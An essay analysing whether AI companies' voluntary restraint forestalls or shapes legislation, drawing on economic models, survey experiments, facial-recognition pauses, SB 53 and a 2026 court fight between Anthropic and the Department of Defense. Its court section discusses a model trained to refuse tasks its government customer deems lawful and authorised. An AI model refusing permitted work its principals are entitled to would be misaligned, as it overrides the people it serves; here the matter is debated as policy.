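*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model of companies that restrain themselves to avoid regulation, using pollution as the example. The companies first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. The public sees what they have done and decides whether to spend time and money campaigning for a law. If people campaign, the companies lobby against them, and the contest determines how strict the law is. The companies then make and sell their products under whatever limits apply.

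In an example with invented numbers, a law would be worth $100 million to the public and winning it would cost campaigners $30 million, for a net gain of $70 million. Suppose the companies voluntarily adopt measures worth $85 million. A campaign could still raise the total to $113 million, but it would cost $28 million, leaving the public with the same $85 million it already has, so people don't campaign. The public is $15 million better off than if the companies had done nothing and people had campaigned for the law. The companies are better off too, because they do less than the law would have required and save the cost of lobbying.

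How much self-restraint companies must offer to prevent a campaign for legislation depends on how hard it is to organise one. If organising is very hard, nobody will campaign and the companies need not do anything. As it gets easier, they have to offer more. It may even become so easy that preventing a campaign would cost the companies more than fighting the law, in which case they give up on self-restraint and fight. So companies may restrain themselves most when the threat of a law is serious but its passage is not yet certain.

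Maxwell and colleagues show that when companies forestall a law in this way, the public is better off than if it had fought for one, provided that each side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works. The comparison is with the law that campaigners would actually have won, which is weaker than the ideal one because citizens far outnumber companies and each is tempted to let the others do the campaigning. Self-restraint can leave the public even further from the ideal law.

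The model also assumes that companies can't undo their voluntary measures, for example because they have built cleaner factories. AI companies can undo most of theirs. Anthropic pledged to pause and dropped the pledge less than two and a half years later. If the companies in the example dropped half of their measures after the campaign ended, the public would keep $42.5 million, well below the $70 million it could have won at the start. It also assumes that citizens know what the voluntary measures are worth to them, but hardly anyone outside an AI company can judge how much a 14-day wait reduces the risk.

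There is some evidence that companies respond to the threat of a law. American factories' releases of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation required it. Maxwell and colleagues found lower releases, relative to the value of goods produced, in states where more people belonged to two large conservation groups. They also point to a federal law that, from 1987, made companies report their releases. Because people could see who was polluting, campaigning became easier and the threat of further rules more credible. California's disclosure law could put similar pressure on AI companies.

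These data suggest that a threat of regulation makes companies more careful, but they do not show the other half of the theory, that the extra care stops legislators from passing anything. In a later model by Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad, *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay. Delay may be tolerable for a pollutant that builds up slowly, but it is much more dangerous for a technology that, according to Amodei, could cause a disaster within a year.

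### Experiments on public support

Researchers have tested crowding out more directly by telling some people about a voluntary measure and then asking whether they want a law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, did this with voters, government officials and environmental activists reached through the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group. The issues included a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

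That last result complicates the case for companies slowing down together. When Anthropic alone delays a model, voters can see its rivals carrying on, so they still have a reason to want a law. The White House accord, which six major companies signed at once with the president beside them, is much closer to the conditions under which voluntary action most reduced demand for regulation. Coordinated restraint would probably make people safer than one company's pause would, but it is also more likely to persuade them that they don't need a law.

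Three behavioural scientists published six experiments on a related effect in 2019, in which people chose climate policies. One policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The other was a "nudge", a mild measure that steers people without forcing them, which would have enrolled households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. Some people could choose only the tax, while others could also choose the nudge or considered it first.

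| People compared | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before considering it | Support for the tax with the nudge available, or after considering it |
|---|---|---|
| 201 American adults | 70% | 55% |
| 401 adults | 72% | 63% |
| 399 adults, told that the tax would raise the cost of necessities | 46% | 38% |
| About 400 adults, also told this | 45% | 26% |
| 409 adults | 61% | 43% |
| 321 graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |

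Support for the carbon tax fell in all six comparisons, and only the drops in the second and third rows are small enough to be due to chance. Support didn't fall when the researchers offered a nudge about retirement savings alongside the tax, so the drops weren't just due to reluctance to choose two policies at once. People seem to have treated the energy nudge as a substitute for the tax. In the first experiment they rated the two as about equally effective, though the tax would cut emissions far more.

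The last experiment, with 757 people, is the most useful for an AI company. Support for the tax was 70 per cent when people considered it first and 60 per cent when they considered the nudge first. But when the researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve, support for the tax was 72 per cent, and people liked the nudge just as much as before. A company that announces a safety measure can likewise say how small it is, rather than present it as proof that the public is safe. Amodei came close to this in November when he called Anthropic's measures first steps and warned against trusting self-regulation as a complete solution.

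Other experiments offer some support to both sides of the debate. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) used a Swiss referendum on holding companies responsible for what they do in other countries. In November 2020, a narrow majority of voters supported the proposal, but it failed because most cantons rejected it, and a milder law took its place. In a vote that close, even a small drop in support for regulation caused by voluntary initiatives could matter.

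Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that when companies announced they were voluntarily adopting practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, public support for laws requiring those practices could instead increase. The effect depended on people's politics. One explanation is that a company that changes its ways shows people that the old way was a problem. This may fit AI better than the carbon tax does, because many people already know that carbon emissions are an issue but might never have thought about AI training until a company stopped doing it.

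### What people think about AI companies

Surveys on AI from 2025 and 2026 measure who people want to make the rules, but not whether a company's restraint changes their minds. The most thorough is an experiment reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, in which Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of imaginary policies. A policy that put safety ahead of innovation was about 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one that put innovation first. Putting governments in charge instead of technology companies made a difference of only about 3 points. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese preferred governments, Brazilians slightly preferred companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.

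American voters look much less divided when the question is only about who should be in charge. In AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a June poll, they preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24 per cent, and required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 to 22 per cent. The smaller difference in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment may mean that people care more about safety than about who provides it. If so, companies that convinced people they were safe could still reduce the demand for a law.

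But the companies would have to convince them first. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults, only 9 per cent thought that AI companies proposed rules mainly to protect the public. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which used answers from 1,099 Americans in 2023, people who trusted AI companies were less supportive of strong regulation. The link disappeared once the analysis accounted for how risky they thought AI was. This is a correlation, but it suggests that trust in the companies lowers support for regulation mainly by making AI seem less dangerous.

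Anthropic's recent restraint probably doesn't weaken demand for a law. The company delayed a model while warning that AI could soon become much harder to control, and people who believed the warning would have become more worried. A quiet programme of audits with reassuring annual reports is more likely to reduce that demand. The older experiments therefore apply better to measures like the White House accord than to a pause that a company explains with a warning about AI's dangers.

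### Facial recognition

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large technology companies held back facial recognition technology while asking for legislation. On 8 June IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software, and called for a national debate about police use. Two days later Amazon stopped police from using its facial recognition service, Rekognition, for one year, hoping to give Congress time to pass suitable rules. The next day Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law grounded in human rights.

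Congress did not use the time to regulate facial recognition. Senators Ed Markey and Jeff Merkley introduced a bill that month to stop federal agencies from using the technology and to discourage local police from doing so. That bill and later versions died. In 2020 and again in 2021, the House passed a police reform bill that would have restricted facial recognition on body cameras, but the Senate never passed it. In 2022 Ted Lieu, who later introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, proposed a bill requiring police to get a warrant to use facial recognition, but it also died.

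In 2021 Amazon extended its one-year pause indefinitely. In early 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project to analyse images and videos with Rekognition. Amazon said that this did not break its promise, which covered police comparing faces in criminal investigations, and that Rekognition had many other functions. Microsoft extended its restrictions in 2024 by banning facial recognition by or for American police departments on its Azure OpenAI service. In 2023 journalists revealed that IBM had won a contract worth about £55 million to build a biometrics system for the British government that would include facial recognition. IBM replied that the system was not for mass surveillance and was consistent with its promise.

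The pauses may have made a federal law less likely by taking some pressure off Congress, since campaigners could no longer embarrass it with the image of Amazon selling surveillance to the police. But Congress had not passed a general privacy law in the years before the pauses either, and the protests would have faded anyway. Cities and states kept legislating, which suggests that people in some places still wanted laws despite the companies' restraint. Boston banned official use of facial recognition later that June, Portland, Oregon, followed in September, and Maine passed a strict state law in 2021.

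The pauses also did little to bring a law closer. Congress loses nothing if it fails to act during the year a company stops selling, and police departments could buy from someone else. Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photographs from the internet, reported in 2021 that more than 3,100 American agencies were using its facial recognition software. Amazon and Microsoft had never been the main suppliers, and a law was most needed to restrain the companies that kept selling.

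Microsoft had already helped to pass a law in Washington state, which Governor Jay Inslee signed in March 2020, more than two months before the company's pause. The law's main sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, worked for Microsoft at the time. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, treat the law as a warning about AI companies that ask for regulation. In their account, the industry opposed rules until campaigners began to demand bans, then supported mild rules to weaken the case for stronger ones. They describe the Washington law as consisting of optional audits and consultation.

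That understates the law, which also requires agencies to publish a report before they use facial recognition and generally requires the police to get a warrant before using it for continuous surveillance. The law didn't prevent stricter local rules, and King County, which includes Seattle, banned its own agencies from using the technology in 2021. But the critics are right that the law regulated a practice that many civil liberties groups wanted to stop. Nobody knows whether a ban could have passed, so it is unclear whether Microsoft's support produced a better law than the state would otherwise have had.

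### From company policy to statute

Aviation is a more hopeful precedent. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes how companies' own safety rules and voluntary standards became law over several decades. He expects AI to follow a similar path, in which individual companies write policies, governments get them to agree on broad goals, and the practices that work become normal across the industry. If some companies still lag behind, legislators can make those practices compulsory and add to them.

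AI safety frameworks have followed roughly this order, from Anthropic's RSP in 2023 to the Seoul promises in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025. But the order doesn't prove that the company policies led to the law. Governments have long required written safety plans from dangerous industries such as nuclear power, and AI companies may have published theirs because they could see regulation coming. Better evidence would show that legislators used the companies' work, or that the law would have been different without it.

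The text of SB 53 contains a sign that self-restraint can speed legislation. In the law's findings, the legislature wrote that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice. It added that some companies' reports were not consistent or complete enough, so the state needed to make reporting compulsory. Voluntary action is supposed to make this argument possible. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it also said that it and other leading laboratories already did what the bill required, which made it hard for its competitors to call the requirements unworkable.

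The companies can't take credit for everything in SB 53. SB 1047 had already called for written safety plans in early 2024, when only a few developers had published a framework. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers and requires developers to tell the state about serious incidents, and experts Newsom appointed after his veto had recommended action on both. The company frameworks seem to have made one part of the law easier to write and harder to oppose.

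The evidence from Europe is weaker. In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice that companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the riskiest models write a safety framework, define tiers of risk by what a model can do, and specify the safeguards each tier needs. The RSP has a similar structure, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that the RSP influenced the code. METR, under an earlier name, had helped to develop the idea of such policies before Anthropic adopted one, so the companies and the European drafters may both have learned from METR.

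In New York and California, the requirements that became law were mostly things the leading companies were already doing or were willing to do. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. California had likewise dropped the strictest parts of SB 1047.

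This pattern fits the theory that voluntary practice gives legislators a starting point, and it fits equally well with the theory that such practice becomes the most they dare to require. Lobbying and the governors' own doubts could also explain it. The companies' policies seem to have influenced what the laws contain, but there is little evidence on whether any law would have failed to pass without them.

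Writing company practice into law without setting a minimum is also risky. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The law did not prevent this because it lets developers rewrite their own frameworks. A legislature that copies a voluntary policy should therefore copy its strictest commitments as well as its format.

### Regulatory capture

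One fear about self-restraint is that it will prevent a law, which is known as crowding out. Another is that it will produce a law that suits the companies. *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains that regulatory capture happens when an industry takes over regulation and turns it to private benefit at the public's expense. A company known for its caution may find it easier to gain access to the officials who write the rules.

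David Sacks made the best-known version of this charge in October 2025, when he was President Trump's AI adviser. He accused Anthropic of fear-mongering and held it mainly responsible for a rush of state laws that he thought was hurting start-ups. The economic reasoning is sound in principle. Suppose a law requires an audit and a compliance team that together cost $10 million a year. That is 0.02 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but 20 per cent for a start-up with revenue of $50 million. The big company might gladly pay if the law kept the start-up out of its market.

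Amodei replied a week later that the rules he supported would cover only the largest developers. SB 53 applies its main duties to companies with revenue of more than $500 million, and Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. For a company that size, the compliance bill in the example would be at most 2 per cent of revenue, and the start-up would pay nothing. This is a good answer to Sacks's complaint about SB 53, but not a complete answer for every proposal, because a threshold based only on computing power covers more companies each year as chips get cheaper.

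Sacks's theory is also hard to reconcile with the Commerce Department's decision in June 2026 to force Anthropic products off the market. An industry that had captured its regulator would not expect such treatment. Nor do the rules Anthropic supports burden only its competitors. They fall on Anthropic itself as well as OpenAI, Google and Meta, but spare the small companies that Sacks wants to protect. They might still favour Anthropic over the other three if it already complies and they don't. Dana and Nadler note a theory in economics that some companies adopt strict standards to bring about tougher rules and raise their rivals' costs.

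A law with that motive behind it could still be good for the public. If a company that already sells cars with better brakes successfully lobbies for a law requiring them, it will profit and fewer people will die. The motive is a reason for legislators to check the details, such as whether the law names the company's own technology or auditors as the standard, but not a reason to reject the requirement itself.

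Critics on the left fear a different kind of capture, in which the industry gets rules that are too weak. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, most of whom worried mainly that the industry would obtain no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. The exemption that answers Sacks can make this problem worse. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the industry, complained in the institute's *What normal Americans not AI companies want for AI* that whenever OpenAI called for regulation, it limited the call to artificial general intelligence or to models above some threshold, which would leave out everything it was already selling.

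Part of West's complaint is now out of date, since the largest developers sell models that the California law covers. But that law addresses catastrophic risk and would do little for a teenager whom a chatbot encourages to harm himself. A company could also use its support for frontier rules to look responsible while fighting rules on children's safety. The best test is whether a company that supports one law also tries to block others. This is why Anthropic's draft federal bill did the company so much harm in October. Brennan and colleagues had warned 16 months earlier that an industry-written federal standard might require little more than disclosure while overriding stricter state laws.

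Companies' calls for regulation also tend to change with the politics of the day. When Nick Clegg of Facebook said in 2021 that regulation of the technology industry was overdue, The New Republic responded scathingly, pointing out that the company had spent almost $20 million on lobbying in Washington the year before. Brennan and colleagues note that Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential, and that 15 months later OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047. By 2025 OpenAI wanted federal requirements on AI companies to be voluntary, and in September 2026 it was asking for mandatory ones again. It may have had good reasons for each change, but legislators who wait for the industry's consent before passing a law may find that the industry has withdrawn it by the time they vote.

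### The case for letting self-regulation replace law

Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, rejects the assumption behind all of these arguments that it would be bad if self-restraint made a law less likely. City Journal quotes him arguing that when an industry adopts "genuinely effective self-regulatory regimes", the threat of outside regulation falls, which is partly why companies adopt them. In his view, legislation moves slowly and its technical definitions go out of date, so officials swing between regulating too much and too little. He concludes that self-regulation offers the best hope of protecting the public without stifling innovation.

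Gavoor's argument is strong. A law on AI safety is meant to make people safer. If companies achieved the same safety without one, it would be odd to regret not having the law, just as nobody needs a law against a practice that everyone has given up. Amodei's complaint that Anthropic's own rigid safety rules used up effort on minor matters also supports Gavoor's doubts about statutes.

It is hard to know whether self-regulation is effective. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on their promises to President Biden, based on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was 52 per cent. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but voters and legislators can't rely on undisclosed work when deciding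 whether a company's promises make legislation less urgent.

City Journal suggests a body for AI similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body could draw on the industry's expertise, write rules quickly and punish members that broke them. But FINRA relies on federal law, which requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it. The Securities and Exchange Commission also approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. Without the requirement to join, a broker who disliked a rule could leave.

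An AI company that finds Gavoor persuasive therefore has a reason to ask Congress for a statute, though a shorter one than Amodei wants. The statute would need to require every frontier developer to join the body, including those that have signed nothing so far, and let a public agency overrule the body.

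## Whether companies have the authority to set limits that legislatures have not

The democratic objection to self-restraint starts from the fact that nobody elected a company's executives. A company that restricts its own technology therefore can't claim to act for the public, as an industry body created by Congress could. Everyone has a stake in which lawful uses of a powerful technology are available, so in a democracy the people's representatives should decide. If they haven't decided, the question stays open rather than passing to the technology's owner, however well informed the owner may be. A retired engineer may know better than the council where her town needs traffic lights, but she has no authority to install them.

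This objection goes further than Friedman's complaint about executives who spend other people's money. It challenges both premise 5 and the weakest of the three conclusions, that a company *may* restrain itself.

But when a legislature has set no limits, a company must still either sell or refuse to sell, and voters have approved neither choice. The objection can't show by itself that the company must sell. That conclusion requires a default rule, and the usual default in a market economy is that a seller may refuse. In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought over whether that default holds when the customer is the military.

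### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out this history. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the terms.

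That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because Hegseth would be calling Claude a danger to national security in one case and essential to it in the other.

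Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He wrote that some uses were beyond what current AI could do safely and reliably. He also argued that if AI-driven mass surveillance of Americans was legal, "this is only because the law has not yet caught up". American agencies can, for instance, buy records of people's movements from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could assemble millions of those records into profiles. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) likewise pointed out that few laws limit what the government can do with AI, so a use could be widely unpopular and still fully legal.

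The department said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore mostly about who decides how the military may use Claude. On 27 February Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He wrote that the American people and their commander-in-chief, "not unelected tech executives", would determine the fate of the armed forces.

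The government's measures went well beyond ending a contract. Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the military and others to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws. No American company had received such a designation before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The Justice Department later told a court that contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers, as the law firm Wiley reported in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

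Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, wrote the memorandum, dated 2 March, that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. Two days later, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

Rivals accepted the department's wording. Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to allow all lawful uses. Within hours of the department's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal that permitted all lawful purposes. OpenAI said the deal also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and barred its models from directing autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy required human control. After criticism, OpenAI and the department added a clearer ban on deliberately monitoring Americans. In April, Google reportedly signed a contract that allowed any lawful government purpose and gave the company no right to veto operations.

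In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". That was harsh, but the two companies' positions on weapons do differ. OpenAI's limit would relax if the department relaxed its policy on human control, whereas Anthropic's would have stayed the same. Some OpenAI and Google employees evidently preferred Anthropic's position. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that they filed a brief supporting it in their personal capacities.

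### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under each of the procurement laws go to a different court. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures before her. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military decisions during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The final rulings also reached opposite results.

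| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Anthropic won on nearly all its claims | The department won, 2–1 |
| Legal meaning of a supply chain risk | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Any person may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Did Anthropic fit it? | No, because it had no hostile purpose | Yes, because training Claude to refuse tasks is a kind of manipulation, whatever the motive |
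| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic rejected a contract term |

The two courts disagreed less about the statutes than their rulings suggest. The appeals judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They also had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions. But they held that the broader law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

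Lin and Judge Gregory Katsas disagreed about the government's motive. Lin pointed to the scale of the penalties and to the department's continued interest in working with Anthropic, a supposed saboteur. In the passages quoted by Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas, writing for the majority, relied on the timeline. Anthropic had argued publicly for limits on AI for years without suffering for it, and the department acted only when negotiations failed. The timeline explains why the department ended the contract much better than it explains why Hegseth tried to stop a company that makes army boots from using Claude for its payroll.

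Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in dissent that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* adds that the majority's reasoning could cover a software company merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to grant the request because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit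 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The request was still pending in late November, which left one designation void and the other in force.

### Declining to supply and governing others

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the department before the September ruling. Yet in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a company becoming part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Lin wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier. Both sides therefore accept that a company may refuse, but they disagree about when refusing becomes governing.

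A company can decline to supply its own work without governing anyone, as long as others remain free to act. It governs when it decides what they may do. A customer whose political pamphlet is turned away can go to another printer, but if the printer owns the only press in the country, he decides what people read.

Anthropic's limits looked like an ordinary refusal in several ways. They had always been in the military's terms, so the department knew about them when it started using Claude. They applied to whole categories of use, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

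The best evidence on the other side is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders stated that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Lin saw this as an offer to loosen the rules, and she found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. But an exception on request can give a company more power than a flat ban. A commander who knows that Claude is unavailable for a task can plan without it, but if he has to call Anthropic in the middle of an operation, an executive's answer may decide what he does. A company that only wants to refuse certain uses should therefore avoid offering to judge individual cases.

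How a company enforces a limit also matters, because a customer can act despite a contract clause and argue about it later, but cannot do so if the model refuses the task. The D.C. Circuit's majority relied on this difference, saying that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might redesign Claude to prevent it from doing work the department considered authorised. Lin found that Anthropic could not alter a model once the military had installed it, and that the department tested each new model before use. A supplier can reduce the remaining worry by disclosing, before anyone depends on a model, what it has trained the model to refuse.

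The number of suppliers may matter most, because a company's refusal has more force when few others can step in. Hegseth told Amodei in February that he had many other vendors, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that Anthropic was seizing a veto. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer tightened its controls to keep its products out of executions, which closed the last open-market source of approved drugs for lethal injection. Each manufacturer had only chosen its customers, but together they made a lawful punishment difficult to carry out. Several states turned to specialist pharmacies, and in 2024 Alabama began using nitrogen gas.

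Frontier AI could reach that point sooner, because a small company can't make a substitute for a frontier model the way a small pharmacy can for a drug. If every American frontier developer refused to let its models be used in autonomous weapons, together they would set defence policy, even though each would only be exercising the right that Thayer accepts.

A limit protects people better when more companies adopt it, but it also looks more like a law that no legislature passed. A limit adopted by only one company is easier to reconcile with democracy, partly because it achieves less. The White House accord avoids some of this difficulty because an elected president signed it, although Congress has never voted on it.

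The democratic objection applies only weakly to most of the restraint that companies practised in 2026. When Anthropic postpones training a model, it doesn't tell anyone else what to do, and no customer or government has a claim to a model that doesn't exist yet. The objection is strongest against restrictions on what powerful customers may do and standards that a few companies write for a whole industry.

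### When the limit binds the state

There are good reasons to treat a government differently from other customers. Voters have no way to remove Amodei, as they can a president who misuses the army. Soldiers may die if a tool fails because its maker disapproves of the mission. A supplier that rules out weapons work is also of limited use to a military. Michael made this point on CNBC in November when he asked, "who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

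One argument for company limits is that a government has powers of arrest and force that private customers lack, so people have more to fear if it misuses AI. A limit on surveillance protects citizens from the government that is supposed to represent them.

Allowing "all lawful uses" lets the department decide on any use Congress has never considered, though the phrase sounds like deference to the legislature. Hegseth's demand came from his own memorandum, and no statute required it. If legislative silence doesn't transfer authority to a company's chief executive, it doesn't obviously transfer it to a cabinet secretary either. The secretary still has the better claim, since he answers to an elected president and depends on Congress for money. That claim covers how the armed forces behave, but it's much less clear that it entitles him to a particular company's help on whatever terms the department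 prefers.

The democratic objection applies more strongly to Anthropic's limit on surveillance than to its limit on autonomous weapons. Anthropic mainly argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. A helicopter maker that states a maximum load isn't making defence policy, and neither is an AI company that reports what its model gets wrong. On surveillance, Anthropic relied more on a political judgment, that the practice was "incompatible with democratic values". Many Americans would agree, but they might also want someone they elected to make that judgment. Anthropic also gave a technical reason, telling the department that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Better engineering could remove that concern, but the political one would remain.

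The department's response also affects other companies. In October, 17 former national security officials asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that no developer could keep a promise to build safe products "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). A later brief from the America First Policy Institute used Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier models against the company (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). A cautious lawyer at another company might conclude that Anthropic was mistaken both to issue the warning and to adopt the safeguard.

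The argument for self-restraint depends on the state's inaction, but here one part of the state was penalising a company for setting its own limits. A heavy enough penalty could excuse a company from keeping such limits. Anthropic told the court that the designation might cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. The majority replied that the company's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion. Anthropic could evidently afford to refuse, but a start-up with one large government contract might not be able to.

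### Critics of self-policing

Other critics worry about private power for nearly the opposite reason. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that AI laboratories should make decisions in the public interest. Democrats in Congress, including Representative Ro Khanna and Senator Elizabeth Warren, share his distrust of self-regulation. In their view, a company that writes its own safety rules is choosing how much risk everyone else must bear.

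Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, welcomes the call to slow down in Amodei's September essay. But she thinks companies that profit from a product should not be the only ones "deciding how much risk our societies should accept", and she suspects his proposals may be an attempt to forestall regulation. She asks who would select the embedded evaluators. She also objects to an oversight body that Demis Hassabis, formerly chief executive of Google DeepMind, has been working on, because AI companies would have too much influence over its funding and organisation.

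Ramos would prefer the government itself to call for a slowdown, since people would have less reason to suspect its motives. The government could use the time to hire experts and set up an independent regulator. She writes that if a company that can't control its AI agents is negligent, a government that fails to act commits "a higher offense".

Ramos and Hegseth both complain that unelected executives are deciding public questions, but Hegseth objected to the restraint itself, and Anthropic could have satisfied him by dropping its two limits. Ramos objects to restraint as a substitute for law. Dropping the limits would worry her more, because the public would bear more risk and still have no say in it. A company can meet her objection by keeping its precautions, supporting a regulator and accepting stricter rules when they come.

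Until a law exists, whatever a company does will affect how much risk the public bears. Ramos therefore can't ask companies to stop choosing, only to choose cautiously and to stop presenting their choices as final.

### Public authorities or answerable participants

The philosophers Waheed Hussain and Jeffrey Moriarty offer a way to tell acceptable private limits from unacceptable ones. Their article *Accountable to Whom?* (2018) criticises Scherer and Palazzo's idea that companies should fill in for the state. Hussain and Moriarty distinguish supervising authorities, which set policy and hold others to account, from functionaries, which carry out tasks and answer to an authority. A city council that sets clean-water standards is a supervising authority, while the firm that runs the treatment plant is a functionary, even if it knows far more about water than the council.

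Hussain and Moriarty complain that Scherer and Palazzo set out to make companies more accountable through public discussion but ended up giving them a supervisory role. If oil companies help write the rules on oil spills, the public loses some control even though it has gained a discussion. Hussain and Moriarty would take companies out of policymaking altogether and leave it to organisations that genuinely represent people's political views, which could include campaign groups if they met certain standards.

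On this account, an AI company may take precautions with its own models, give legislators evidence and carry out rules that others have made, but it may not sit on the body that decides how much danger is acceptable. The six signatories of the White House accord violate this limit when they meet to set standards for themselves. Embedded evaluators are acceptable if they answer to a public body, but more doubtful while the company chooses them.

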